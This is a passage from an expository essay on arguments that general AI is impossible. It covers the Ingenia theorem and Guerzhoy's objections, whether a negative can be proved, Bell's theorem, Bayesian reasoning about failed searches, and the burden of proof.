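The proof uses a second problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with human thought. Here each example is a pair (x, y), in which x has n binary digits and y is a single digit, 0 or 1. There is a length limit k, and a promise that one of two things is true:

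- *Perfect:* some efficient program M, no longer than k, always predicts y correctly from x, so that Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
- *Chance:* every program M no longer than k does barely better than a coin toss, so that Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to determine which case is true, using only examples. Work by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara in 2022 implies that this is intractable, even though the cases are very far apart. Roughly, a perfect short program may be so well hidden in the data that nobody could find it or even detect that it exists.

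Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a tractable method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human behaviour in it, set K = k, and run the learning method.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

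If a perfect program exists, each run has a reasonable chance of producing a program that beats a coin toss, so at least one run almost certainly will. If no program beats a coin toss, no run can find one. The answer is therefore almost always correct, so a tractable method for AI-by-Learning would also be a tractable method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, AI-by-Learning must be too. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

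They conclude from the theorem that any system engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of it such as language or reasoning. Building the parts separately wouldn't help, they argue, because a quick way to make and combine the parts would also be a quick way to make the whole. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human only in careless tests and fail even the theorem's very low standard.

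That last claim is hard to reconcile with language models. Writing is a kind of human behaviour, and a language model correctly predicts the next word of a newspaper article far more often than random picks from a dictionary would. This suggests that engineers may not face the theorem's worst case, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about what happens as n grows without limit.

### Guerzhoy's objection

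Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. They describe AI-by-Learning with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets D be any distribution from which a tractable process can generate examples. Step 1 of the reduction gives the learning method data that have nothing to do with people. A method that worked only on human behaviour might fail on such data, and that would not show that it fails on human behaviour.

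The proof therefore shows that no tractable method can learn every pattern that looks learnable. Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, notes that researchers have essentially known this since the 1980s. The proof doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the patterns that are too hard to learn.

He illustrates the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. If one replaces "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label", the same steps of the proof lead to the conclusion that learning to classify ImageNet photographs is intractable. Yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012.

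Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that ImageNet pictures have a limited size, whereas their theorem concerns ever more complex situations. Guerzhoy avoids this reply with a simpler example, learning to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. A program can learn this from examples and apply it to pictures of any size, since it only has to average the brightness of the pixels. Yet the same substitution would "prove" that learning this task is intractable too.

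A problem can be hard in the worst case but easy in the case someone has to solve. Guerzhoy illustrates this with SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula such as "(a or b) and (not-a or c)" can be made true by choosing which letters are true. SAT is NP-hard, but if no bracket contains more than two terms, as in this example, a simple method solves it quickly however long the formula is. Showing that a particular formula is a case of SAT therefore doesn't show that it is hard to solve.

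The point is even stronger for a single distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program generates human behaviour. A learning method that ignored all the examples and printed that program would solve AI-by-Learning for human behaviour almost immediately, given enough memory. Nobody knows which program to print, but complexity theory measures how the work grows across a range of problems, and doesn't account for people's ignorance about one of them. Anyone proving that learning human behaviour is intractable would therefore have to specify which range of problems human behaviour belongs to, and why a learner must be able to handle the whole range.

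This also undermines the claim that real engineers must have a harder task than Dr. Ingenia. Her perfect data make her task easier than theirs, but having to handle every possible distribution makes it much harder.

### Three barriers to a repair

Guerzhoy discusses three ways to repair the proof and finds a serious obstacle to each, but he doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

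One repair would replace the arbitrary D with the real distribution of human behaviour. The proof would then need a mathematical definition of that distribution, which nobody has. Showing that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary might be enough, but human behaviour seems highly structured. Human chess moves obey the rules of chess, and human sentences mostly obey a grammar. Requiring D to be easy to generate doesn't help much, because a tractable process can also generate nonsense that no person would say.

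Another way to repair the argument would be to find a part of human behaviour that is provably too hard to learn. People can follow algorithms with pencil and paper, and some algorithms scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could learn to predict the output from examples. But people have limited memories and write down the steps as they work. If the data include those steps or a description of the algorithm, learning may be easy. Removing that information makes the task unnatural. Guerzhoy compares it to predicting messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key. Another person who saw only the inputs and outputs couldn't predict the encrypted messages either, so failing at this task would not show that a machine is less able than people.

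The remaining obstacle is inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some patterns over others that fit the same examples. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 expects 8, although infinitely many rules fit those numbers and continue the series differently. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learner is better than another on average over all possible problems, so a learner does well only if its bias suits the problem. For example, networks that recognise photographs often apply the same small detectors to every part of the picture. This builds in the assumption that a cat looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture, which holds for photographs but not for most conceivable data.

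Someone who wants to prove that human behaviour is unlearnable would thus have to show that no bias people could build into a machine would enable it to learn that behaviour. Guerzhoy allows that engineers may never find a suitable bias, but he knows of no proof that they can't. Children are evidence that one exists, since within a few years they learn to speak and act in recognisably human ways from a limited number of examples. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly reply that a child begins with a brain that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce. But that head start is itself an inductive bias, and the theorem allows Dr. Ingenia to use any method she likes, including one that starts with a similar advantage.

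### Later exchanges

A Neerlandistiek report (2024) of a talk by van Rooij states the theorem more cautiously, describing the task of learning a model of human cognition from examples as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This wording allows that well-chosen assumptions could make the problem tractable, which is close to Guerzhoy's point about bias.

In a 2026 psychology journal article, van Rooij and Olivia Guest repeated that scaling AI up to human-level cognition is intractable, but they didn't address the objection that the proof covers arbitrary distributions. Much of the article is about a different question, whether AI systems can serve as theories of the mind. According to Radboud University, they compare AI systems with tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them. That is a good reason for psychologists not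 to mistake a successful program for an explanation, but it has no bearing on whether the program succeeds.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that physical processes on Earth have already produced beings with human-level language. If producing such beings is computationally intractable, he argues, then either there are tractable methods for NP-hard problems or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds the first easier to believe.

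A third possibility, which follows from his own earlier objection, is that the general problem is intractable but the particular case that evolution solved was not. Evolution also didn't work by learning from examples of human behaviour, so its success doesn't directly refute a theorem about that method. But it does count against the broader claim, in van Rooij and colleagues' abstract, that creating systems with human-level cognition is intrinsically intractable.

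### The weak point in each argument

The two arguments have different weak points. Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends entirely on the empirical claim that human behaviour and its surroundings lack the lasting regularities a learner would need. If this were true, their conclusion about machine learning would be plausible without much mathematics. But they support the claim mainly with a definition of complex systems and the failure of known methods, and their remark about brains counts against it.

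Van Rooij and colleagues prove their theorem under the usual unproven assumptions about NP-hard problems. The proof doesn't depend on the world being irregular, since Dr. Ingenia's examples come from one fixed distribution. To apply it to human behaviour, they need a reason to think that this behaviour is about as hard to learn as the worst distribution the proof covers. They don't provide one, and the obvious structure of human behaviour suggests that it is easier. How much easier is unknown, so their conclusion about the next few decades could still be true, but the theorem isn't evidence for it.

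Neither argument depends on the size of a model. Landgrebe and Smith say more computing power would make no difference, and Dr. Ingenia can raise her memory limit K as often as she likes. Someone who thinks a trillion parameters are too few because a brain has a hundred trillion synapses needs a separate argument.

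## Whether a negative can be proved

Lucas, Landgrebe and Smith, and van Rooij and colleagues all claim that something does not exist, either a program that matches the human mind or a workable way of finding one. Each argument has a weak point, but finding it takes some work. If "you cannot prove a negative" were true, that work would be unnecessary, because all such arguments would fail.

Many people who should know better accept the slogan "you cannot prove a negative." The philosopher Steven Hales argued against it in a short essay, *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005). Hales mentions that Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, conceded on television that you cannot prove a negative, and that Richard Dawkins wrote that we can never absolutely prove the non-existence of anything. Hales says that no professional logicians accept the slogan.

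### Hales's case against the slogan

If "a negative" means any statement with "not" or "no" in it, the slogan is false. The law of non-contradiction, that no statement is both true and false, is a negative, and logicians can prove it without premises. The slogan is also a negative, so anyone who proved it would refute it. Hales adds that every statement P is equivalent to "not not-P", so if nobody could prove a negative, nobody could prove anything. For example, anyone who proves that Paris is in France also proves that Paris is not outside France.

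A defender of the slogan could fairly call this a trick. People who use it usually have universal negatives in mind, such as "there are no unicorns", and "Paris is not outside France" isn't one. But the narrower slogan is false as well. "There is no elephant in this room" is a universal negative, and anyone can establish it by looking around. Meanwhile "all swans are white" has no negative word in it, but it is the same claim as "no swan is any colour but white", and is exactly as hard to prove. In general,

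¬∃x F(x) ↔ ∀x ¬F(x),

so "nothing is F" and "everything is non-F" are two ways of writing one claim. What makes a claim hard to check by looking is how many cases it covers and how easy they are to reach.

The University of Texas at Austin's *Is It Really Impossible to Prove a Negative?* gives a hard example, the claim that there is no life except on Earth. To prove it, people would have to examine the entire universe by foolproof methods or reason from a sufficiently exact model of it. Neither is likely. But in easier cases, reasoning from a model works very well. Chemists know without searching that there is no undiscovered element between hydrogen and helium, because an element's place depends on how many protons its atoms have. Hydrogen has one and helium has two, and there is no whole number in between.

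Hales gives an argument of this type about unicorns:

1. If unicorns had existed, there would be evidence of them in the fossil record.
2. There is no such evidence.
3. So unicorns never existed.

If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Hales admits that he hasn't proved the premises, but points out that if every premise needed its own proof, nobody would ever finish proving anything, positive or negative. It is still reasonable to doubt a particular premise. The first is a little shaky, because most species that ever lived have left no known fossils, though a recent animal the size of a horse would be more likely than most to leave some. That doubt is about the fossil record, so "you can't prove a negative" is irrelevant to it.

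Evidence never makes a negative certain, which may be all that people who use the slogan mean, but it never makes a positive claim about the world certain either. Hales's example is the belief that water, not chocolate, will come out of the kitchen tap, which rests entirely on past experience of taps. The philosopher Richard Heck (2009) similarly complains that being told one can't prove a negative is unhelpful, because outside mathematics one can rarely "prove" anything in the strict sense. A. C. Grayling, in Prospect's *Grayling's question*, distinguishes two senses of "proof". In mathematics and logic, a proof is watertight and a computer can check it mechanically. Everywhere else, proving something means giving so much evidence for it that rejecting it would be irrational. The slogan seems plausible only if one demands the first kind of proof for negatives and accepts the second kind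 for everything else.

### A proof that covers infinitely many cases

Gusfield (2024) writes at the start of *Yes You Can Prove a Negative!*, a book of impossibility proofs for lay readers, that in mathematics the slogan "you cannot prove a negative" "simply is not true". A puzzle about dominoes shows how such a proof can work.

Cut two diagonally opposite corner squares off a chessboard, which leaves 62 squares. Each domino covers two neighbouring squares. Can 31 dominoes cover the board exactly? Someone could try thousands of arrangements, fail every time, and still wonder about the next one. But no arrangement works, for the following reason:

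1. Neighbouring squares have different colours, so a domino always covers one light square and one dark square.
2. Therefore 31 dominoes cover 31 light squares and 31 dark squares.
3. A full chessboard has 32 squares of each colour. Opposite corners lie on one diagonal, and all the squares on a diagonal have the same colour.
4. Cutting off the two corners therefore leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other.
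5. So 31 dominoes cannot cover the board.

A computer could also settle this by checking every arrangement, because a chessboard allows only finitely many. But the same reasoning applies to every larger square board with an even number of squares along each side. If the side has n squares, removing the two corners leaves n²/2 − 2 squares of one colour and n²/2 of the other. Nobody could check all of these boards, because there are infinitely many, but the proof covers them all because it uses a fact about every domino. A similar proof against general AI would need a fact about every program that prevents it from being generally intelligent.

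Computer scientists do have proofs about every program. The best known shows that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose that one could, and call it H. Given the text of any program p and any input x, H always finishes and correctly answers "stops" or "runs forever". Then a programmer could use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program p and does this:

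- It asks H what p does when p's own text is the input.
- If H answers "stops", D runs forever.
- If H answers "runs forever", D stops.

When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H answers that it stops, and it stops if H answers that it runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so there is no such H. Panigrahy and Sharan used a variant of D in their theorem about accuracy and trust. Turing described a similar result in 1950, in which a machine has to determine whether another machine will ever answer "yes" to any question.

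The proof rules out every possible H, including programs that nobody has written yet, so it shows that a universal negative about computers can be proved. It does not rule out a program that answers correctly about most programs and gives up on the rest, which is roughly what human programmers do.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected more than forty results and conjectures of this type and sorted them by how they work. Some, like the halting proof, concern the limits of deduction. Others concern what a learner can infer from limited data, causes that cannot be told apart using any data, aims that conflict, or tasks that would take too much computing. None of the entries rules out general AI, and the survey assumes that intelligent behaviour is computable. Many of the results limit what anyone can predict, verify or guarantee about an AI system. Majumdar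 likewise argues that no system can certify its own general intelligence from within, and adds that this is not an argument against progress in AI.

### Bell's theorem

Some people who think general AI is impossible also reject the slogan, for the obvious reason that it stands in their way. One of them is Eric Holloway, a computer engineer who believes that human thought is not computation. In Mind Matters' *The Flawed Logic behind “Thinking” Computers, Part II*, he imagines a "positive realist" who insists that some positive whole number solves

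3 + x = 1.

A "positive realist" believes that some positive number solves x + 3 = 1. Nobody has found such a number, but the positive realist replies that nobody has checked them all. Subtracting 3 from both sides gives x = −2, so no positive number works. Holloway accuses AI researchers of believing in an "algorithm of the gaps", because whenever a program falls short, they assume that a better one is still to be found. He is right that a proof could refute them without testing every program, but the equation only illustrates such a proof, and he still has to supply one for AI.

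In a later Mind Matters article, *Is True Artificial Intelligence Possible?*, Holloway gives two examples from physics. The first is that the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines. The second is a theorem that the physicist John Bell published in 1964.

The theorem concerns pairs of particles that fly from a common source to two distant measuring stations. At one station an experimenter chooses between two settings, a and a′. At the other, someone chooses between b and b′. Each measurement gives +1 or −1. Suppose that each particle leaves the source with instructions that fix its result for either setting, and that nothing done at one station affects the other. Let A and A′ be the results that one particle's instructions give for a and a′, and let B and B′ be the other particle's results for b and b′. Then

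AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one of the brackets is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore always 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs cannot be more than 2. If E(a, b) is the average product of the two results under settings a and b, it follows that

E(a, b) + E(a, b′) + E(a′, b) − E(a′, b′) ≤ 2.

Quantum mechanics predicts that the left side can reach 2√2, or about 2.83, for certain pairs of particles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004), experiments since the 1970s have, with few exceptions, agreed with quantum mechanics, and in 2015 experimenters closed the two main loopholes in the earlier tests. The proof also covers theories in which the source fixes only the probabilities of the results.

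So Bell did prove a negative, and it covers every theory of a certain kind, including theories nobody has thought of. But the proof assumes that correlations between the stations must have a local explanation in what happened at the source, that the experimenters' choice of settings is independent of the state of the particles, and that each measurement has a single result. People who accept the "many-worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics deny the last assumption. The experiments show that at least one of the assumptions is false, and physicists and philosophers still argue about which. Holloway's claim that the experiments demonstrated action at a distance is therefore too strong.

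The theorem also doesn't rule out all hidden instructions. Louis de Broglie proposed a theory with hidden variables in the 1920s, and David Bohm revived it in 1952. It reproduces the predictions of quantum mechanics by letting the apparatus at one station affect results at the other. Before proving his own theorem, Bell examined several earlier proofs that hidden variables were impossible, including John von Neumann's, published in 1932, and concluded that each relied on a premise without physical justification. De Broglie and Bohm's theory was already a counterexample. An argument against general AI could likewise have correct mathematics but rest on an unjustified premise.

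Holloway's plan for such an argument is sensible. He would find something that no algorithm can do, such as deciding whether any given program will halt, and show that people can do it. Lucas tried the same thing with Gödel sentences. Holloway's evidence is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles by François Chollet, on which people scored about 85% and the best program 30%. He reasons that each puzzle requires the solver to derive a new principle, so we can model the solver as a "halting oracle", an imaginary device that knows whether any program will halt.

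That doesn't follow, because the answer to each puzzle is a finite pattern of coloured squares, which a very short program could print. No puzzle therefore requires an oracle. The gap in scores has also closed. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's language model o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computing. Holloway had acknowledged that it remained to be seen how well the results would hold up.

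### What is right in the slogan

The journalist Tom Standage (2011) defends the slogan in *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe*. He complains that people often demand proof that a new technology does no harm, and compares this to proving that there are no black swans, which Europeans had never seen until they reached Australia. Even if people look for harm in every way they can think of and find none, the technology may still be harmful in some other way.

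The saying "you cannot prove a negative" is correct about searches. The list of possible programs is endless, so no number of failed AI projects could prove that every future project will fail.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made a similar point in a passage quoted in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022). He objected to people who immediately declare "Friendly AI", a very powerful AI that would reliably be good to people, impossible. He wrote that the claim that nobody can build a heavier-than-air flying machine is "quantified over every single approach that anyone ever has or ever will think up", so a single counterexample refutes it. He also noticed that people sometimes use "impossible" to mean that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and sometimes to mean only "I can't see any way to do that." He admitted that he had always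 used the word in the second sense.

Yudkowsky was asking people to study a problem closely before they call it impossible, which leaves open that someone could show it is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes him approvingly and then tries to prove that people cannot fully control advanced AI. That attempt is consistent with Yudkowsky's advice, whether or not his proofs succeed.

### How much a failed search shows

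Standage adds that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. This is false as a general rule. If we would probably have found something by now had it existed, then not finding it is evidence that it doesn't exist. A better search makes that evidence stronger.

For example, suppose 300 people take a new drug and none is harmed. If the drug harmed one person in a hundred, the chance of seeing no harm would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the trial is strong evidence against a risk that large. If the drug harmed one person in a hundred thousand, the chance of seeing no harm would be 99.7%, so the trial is almost no evidence against a risk that small. Standage's warning applies much better to the rare harm than to the common one.

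The same reasoning works for general AI. Let "barrier" stand for anything that would make every attempt to build it fail. Let b be the probability that there is a barrier, before one considers whether anyone has succeeded, and let s be the chance that somebody would have succeeded by now if there were none. With a barrier, failure so far is certain. Without one, its probability is 1 − s. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a barrier given the failure is

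P(barrier | failure) = b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − s)).

At even odds (b = 0.5), a barrier exists in 100 of 200 possible histories. All 100 of those end in failure. If s is 20%, 80 of the histories without a barrier also end in failure, so a barrier exists in 100 of the 180 failures, or about 56%. If s is 90%, only 10 of the histories without a barrier end in failure, so a barrier exists in 100 of 110, or about 91%. The lack of success so far can therefore be very weak or quite strong evidence of a barrier, depending on s.

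The starting odds matter too. Someone who initially gave a barrier a 10% chance would move to about 12% in the first case and 53% in the second.

Repeated failures can strengthen the evidence for a barrier. If each of ten independent attempts would have a 20% chance of success without a barrier, the chance that all ten would fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Ten failures would then raise the probability of a barrier from 50% to about 90%. But if all ten attempts used computers that were too weak, they wouldn't be independent, and the last nine failures would add little to the evidence from the first.

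### Decades without general AI

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats AI's long history of disappointment as evidence of a barrier. In 1950, Turing estimated that a computer would need to store about a billion binary digits to do well in his "imitation game", in which a questioner tries to tell a computer from a person by typed conversation. He expected that in about fifty years such a computer would play well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. The Manchester computer, one of the machines in use in 1950, stored about 165,000 binary digits, roughly one six-thousandth of his estimate.

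His estimate was for five minutes of conversation, and general AI may need much more. If the early machines were too small to run any suitable program, then s was zero for those years. Failure was then certain with or without a permanent barrier, so it doesn't change the odds that there is one. Only failures in more recent years, with much larger computers, can change the odds much.

Nobody knows exactly when computers became powerful enough, or whether they have, so there is no agreed value of s. Landgrebe and Smith think computing power doesn't matter, but they can't expect to persuade someone who disagrees by citing failures that weak computers would explain equally well. Optimists who were confident decades ago that general AI would exist by now were in effect assigning s a high value, and they should have become noticeably less confident that it is possible. Those who expected it to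 take much longer have less reason to change their minds.

The calculation also treats the record as a plain failure. Chen, Belkin and colleagues would deny this, because they think general AI already exists. Even if they are wrong, programs that improve steadily are different evidence from programs that get nowhere, and a formula with only two outcomes treats them alike.

### Turing on the machines people have seen

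Turing collected a list of things that people said no machine would ever do, including having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, and doing something really new. People usually offered no support for these claims, and Turing suspected that they were inductions from the machines people had seen. Someone who has seen thousands of machines, each ugly, limited to one narrow purpose, and useless for anything slightly different, naturally concludes that machines in general are like that.

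He compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The children have plenty of evidence, but it all comes from one place. Similarly, nearly all the machines people had seen by 1950 had very little storage, and Turing thought this explained many of their limitations. Until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits was very rare. In his view, the complaint that a machine's behaviour lacked variety just meant that it couldn't store much.

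Turing treated Ada Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine the same way. In the 1840s she wrote that the Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, "has no pretensions to originate anything". Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to think it could. But the Engine was a universal computer, so if any digital computer can originate something, the Engine could have too, given enough storage and speed and the right program.

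Turing's diagnosis, that people generalize from the machines they have seen, fits some recent claims well. Denning, for example, generalizes from one type of program to all computers by inferring their limits from the failure of Cyc, a project that relied on hand-written facts. The diagnosis doesn't fit Lucas or van Rooij and colleagues, whose arguments don't depend on whether anyone has ever built a computer. It also applies to some arguments on the other side, such as concluding from several years of progress in language models that they will keep improving until they can do everything.

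### The arguments compared

The main arguments for impossibility support their conclusions in very different ways. The table gives each argument's type, the premise most open to doubt, and what would follow if the argument were sound.

| Argument | Kind of argument | Premise most in doubt | What it would establish if sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's theorem (Lucas, Penrose) | Deduction from a theorem of logic | People can know that their own mathematical reasoning is consistent or sound | No program fully matches human mathematicians |
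| Infinite choice barrier | Deduction from a theorem about programs | People meet a standard of near-perfection that no program can meet | No program can equal human decision-making in general |
| Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning | Deduction from strict definitions | None in the proof, but few people would define "human-level" so strictly | No system has all three properties as defined |
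| Chinese room | Thought experiment | If the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in the system does | Running a program is not enough for understanding, though it may be enough for every task |
| Paper test | Thought experiment | A process worked out on paper cannot be intelligent, whatever it achieves | Computers lack intelligence in some sense separate from what they can do |
| Tacit knowledge | Induction from human skills and past projects | Machines cannot pick up such knowledge from recordings, conversation or practice | Computers will fall short at tasks that depend on it |
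| Consciousness needs more than computation | Philosophical and biological argument | Symbols need a conscious interpreter, or only living things are conscious | No program is conscious, which limits ability only if some task requires consciousness |
| Complex systems | Theory of complex systems, plus the failure of known methods | Human behaviour lacks lasting regularities that a machine could learn | Nobody will ever obtain the models that general AI needs |
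| AI-by-Learning | Deduction from assumptions about hard problems | Human behaviour is about as hard to learn as the worst case | No practical method can learn human-like behaviour from examples as situations grow more complex |

### What the slogan cannot do

None of the objections in the table depends on the conclusion being negative. A valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion, even if that conclusion is negative. So to reject Lucas's argument, a critic has to find a false or doubtful premise or a mistake in the reasoning. Similarly, if an argument makes its conclusion only probable, a critic can dispute the evidence or how much it supports the conclusion. Hales suspects that people often use the slogan "you can't prove a negative" because they want to keep believing something despite the evidence. A believer in general AI who answered every failed project with the slogan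 would be doing that.

The slogan also doesn't support the claim that general AI is possible, because a barrier could exist even if nobody could ever prove it.

The slogan "you cannot prove a negative" would even count against the people who use it. "There is no barrier to general AI" is a universal negative, since it denies that any obstacle, known or unknown, would defeat every attempt. If the slogan were true, nobody could prove that claim either. But somebody could prove it by building a generally intelligent system.

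## Who has to prove what

People who say "you cannot prove a negative" sometimes mean that whoever makes a claim has to prove it, and that until they do, others can go on believing the opposite. This argument doesn't depend on the slogan being true. It appeals to the burden of proof, the duty of one party in a dispute to give reasons before the other must answer. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, defines it as an allocation that sets how strong an argument one side needs to persuade the other reasonably. Asking the other person for reasons may be fair, but believing the opposite just because they haven't given any is much harder to justify.

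### Courts, debates and science

In a criminal trial the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, because convicting an innocent person seems worse than letting a guilty one go. The defence can win by showing that the prosecution's case is too weak. In most civil cases a claimant needs only a "preponderance of the evidence", which usually means the claim is more likely true than not. Between these two standards is "clear and convincing" evidence. The burden can also change with the issue. For example, a defendant who pleads insanity may have to prove it.

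*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) separates two duties that lawyers both call the "burden of proof". The burden of persuasion stays with one party for the whole trial. The burden of production, the duty to bring evidence on a particular issue, can move back and forth. The paper adapts an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B opposes it. M will invest only if the property looks profitable, so if nobody says anything, B gets his way. A therefore has the burden of persuasion. If A cites a town planner who expects prices to rise, B has a reason to answer, perhaps by pointing out that the planner is A's brother-in-law, but B never has to prove that the investment would lose money.

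Walton distinguishes a dispute, in which each side has to prove the opposite of what the other says, from a disagreement in which one side makes a claim and the other only doubts it. "General AI is possible" and "general AI is impossible" are opposites, so anyone who asserts either one has to give reasons. Someone who says only "you haven't convinced me" has much less to prove. The problem arises when a doubter starts to assert the opposite claim but still expects to have no more to prove than before.

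An astronomer doesn't have to argue that the Earth is round every time she mentions it, but a chemist who announces cold fusion has to show the evidence at once. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* explains this by separating the duty to have evidence from the duty to present it. The astronomer's evidence must meet the same standard as a flat-earther's, but her colleagues don't ask for it because repeating it would waste time.

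If people only want to know what is true, the duty to have evidence is the same for both sides, because

P(impossible) = 1 − P(possible).

The probability that general AI can be built from computation alone and the probability that it can't add up to 100%, so evidence that raises one by ten percentage points lowers the other by ten. Neither side of the dispute can therefore claim to be right by default.

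The philosopher William Lycan has proposed that anyone who calls something impossible, when it isn't obviously so, should give an argument. This is sensible advice about who should argue next, but it doesn't entitle anyone to believe without evidence that the thing is possible. For example, it isn't obviously impossible for Goldbach's conjecture about sums of primes to be true, or for it to be false. But truths of arithmetic could not have been otherwise, so one of the two is impossible, and nobody knows which.

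### The argument from ignorance

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is true because nobody has proved it false, or that it is false because nobody has proved it true. People use it on both sides of the AI dispute:

- Nobody has proved that general AI is impossible, so it is possible.
- Nobody has shown that general AI is possible, so it is impossible.

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* quotes Richard Gaskins, who thought that "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong" had become a common style of public debate. If neither side has a proof, both can argue this way from true premises and reach contradictory conclusions, so this form of argument can't be reliable in general.

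Both versions have failed in the past. For over two thousand years nobody could prove that it is impossible to construct, with ruler and compass, a square with the same area as a given circle, but Ferdinand von Lindemann's work showed in 1882 that it is. Until 1953 nobody had shown that a person could climb to the top of Everest and come back, although it was possible.

Some arguments from ignorance are reasonable, however. In Walton's example, a thorough investigation finds no evidence that a man named Bob is a spy, so the investigators can tentatively conclude that he isn't one. As with other failed searches, the strength of this conclusion depends on how likely they were to find evidence if he were a spy.

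It seems stranger to conclude that something does exist because nobody has disproved it. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, discuss the textbook example "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't", and show that even arguments of this form can be good. Suppose someone organising a staff picnic argues that Smith is coming because he hasn't said he isn't. If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, this is hardly any evidence. If everyone has replied, he must have said yes.

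The three psychologists tested such arguments on 72 students, who rated them from 0 to 10. In an example about a library's electronic catalogue, the students gave an average of 6.2 to the inference that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue didn't list it as missing. They gave an average of 4.0 to the inference that the book was missing because the catalogue didn't list it as on the shelf. Library users know that catalogues usually record when a book is out, so the lack of a record that a book is missing can be better evidence than the lack of a record that it is on the shelf.

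The lack of an impossibility proof is therefore good evidence for general AI only if someone would probably have found a proof by now, had general AI been impossible. Suppose the chance of this is 10% and someone starts at even odds. By the same calculation as for failed AI projects, the lack of a proof raises the probability that general AI is possible only to about 53%. If the chance were 90%, the probability would rise to about 91%. The history of squaring the circle suggests that impossibility proofs can take a very long time to find. And if general AI is impossible only in practice, there may be no mathematical proof to find, so the lack of one would not be evidence that general AI is possible.

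Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, call the textbook examples of that argument weak rather than unsound. One example is that ghosts exist because no one has proved they don't. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, say it is weak because people already think ghosts unlikely and have no good way of detecting them. Most people don't find general AI as unlikely as ghosts, but they also have no good way of finding a proof that it is impossible.

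### Does the positive claim carry the burden?

Walton notes that the legal maxim "He who asserts must prove" has many exceptions. One concerns people who were partly to blame for their own injuries. When Walton wrote, some American states required the injured person to prove that they had not been careless, while England and other American states required the defendant to prove that the injured person had been careless. The disputed fact was the same under both rules, so its content can't have determined who had to prove it. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* also rejects the maxim as a general rule, because someone who asserts the obvious needn't defend it, and someone who believes a thing without saying so still needs a reason.

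In arguments about AI the maxim usually takes a narrower form, in which whoever makes the positive claim must prove it and whoever denies it owes nothing. But either side can word its claim either way:

| | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| General AI is possible | At least one program would be generally intelligent | No barrier defeats every program |
| General AI is impossible | Some barrier defeats every program | No program would be generally intelligent |

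The rule that whoever makes a positive claim must prove it can't settle who has to prove what about general AI, because both sides can naturally state their views as claims that something exists. One side can say that a certain kind of machine could exist, while Penrose's view can be put as "the brain does something that no program can do." If rewording a claim could move the burden of proof, the first person to find a negative wording would win the argument.

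Readers don't seem to treat negative conclusions as special either. In another experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 73 people judged short dialogues about topics such as whether it is beneficial to privatise public transport. On average, they rated arguments for the positive conclusion 4.5 out of 10 and arguments for the negative one 4.3. The reliability of the source made much more difference. Arguments averaged 5.6 when the evidence came from a reliable source and 3.2 when it came from an unreliable one.

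### Stronger claims need more evidence

It works better to assign the burden of proof by how much a claim rules out. A claim can't be more probable than anything it implies. "Nobody will ever build general AI" implies "nobody will build it by 2050", so someone who is 70% confident of the 2050 claim can be at most 70% confident of "never". Similarly, "someone will inevitably build it" implies that someone could. Both "never" and "inevitably" therefore need far more support than "nobody has shown it yet", which only describes the record so far.

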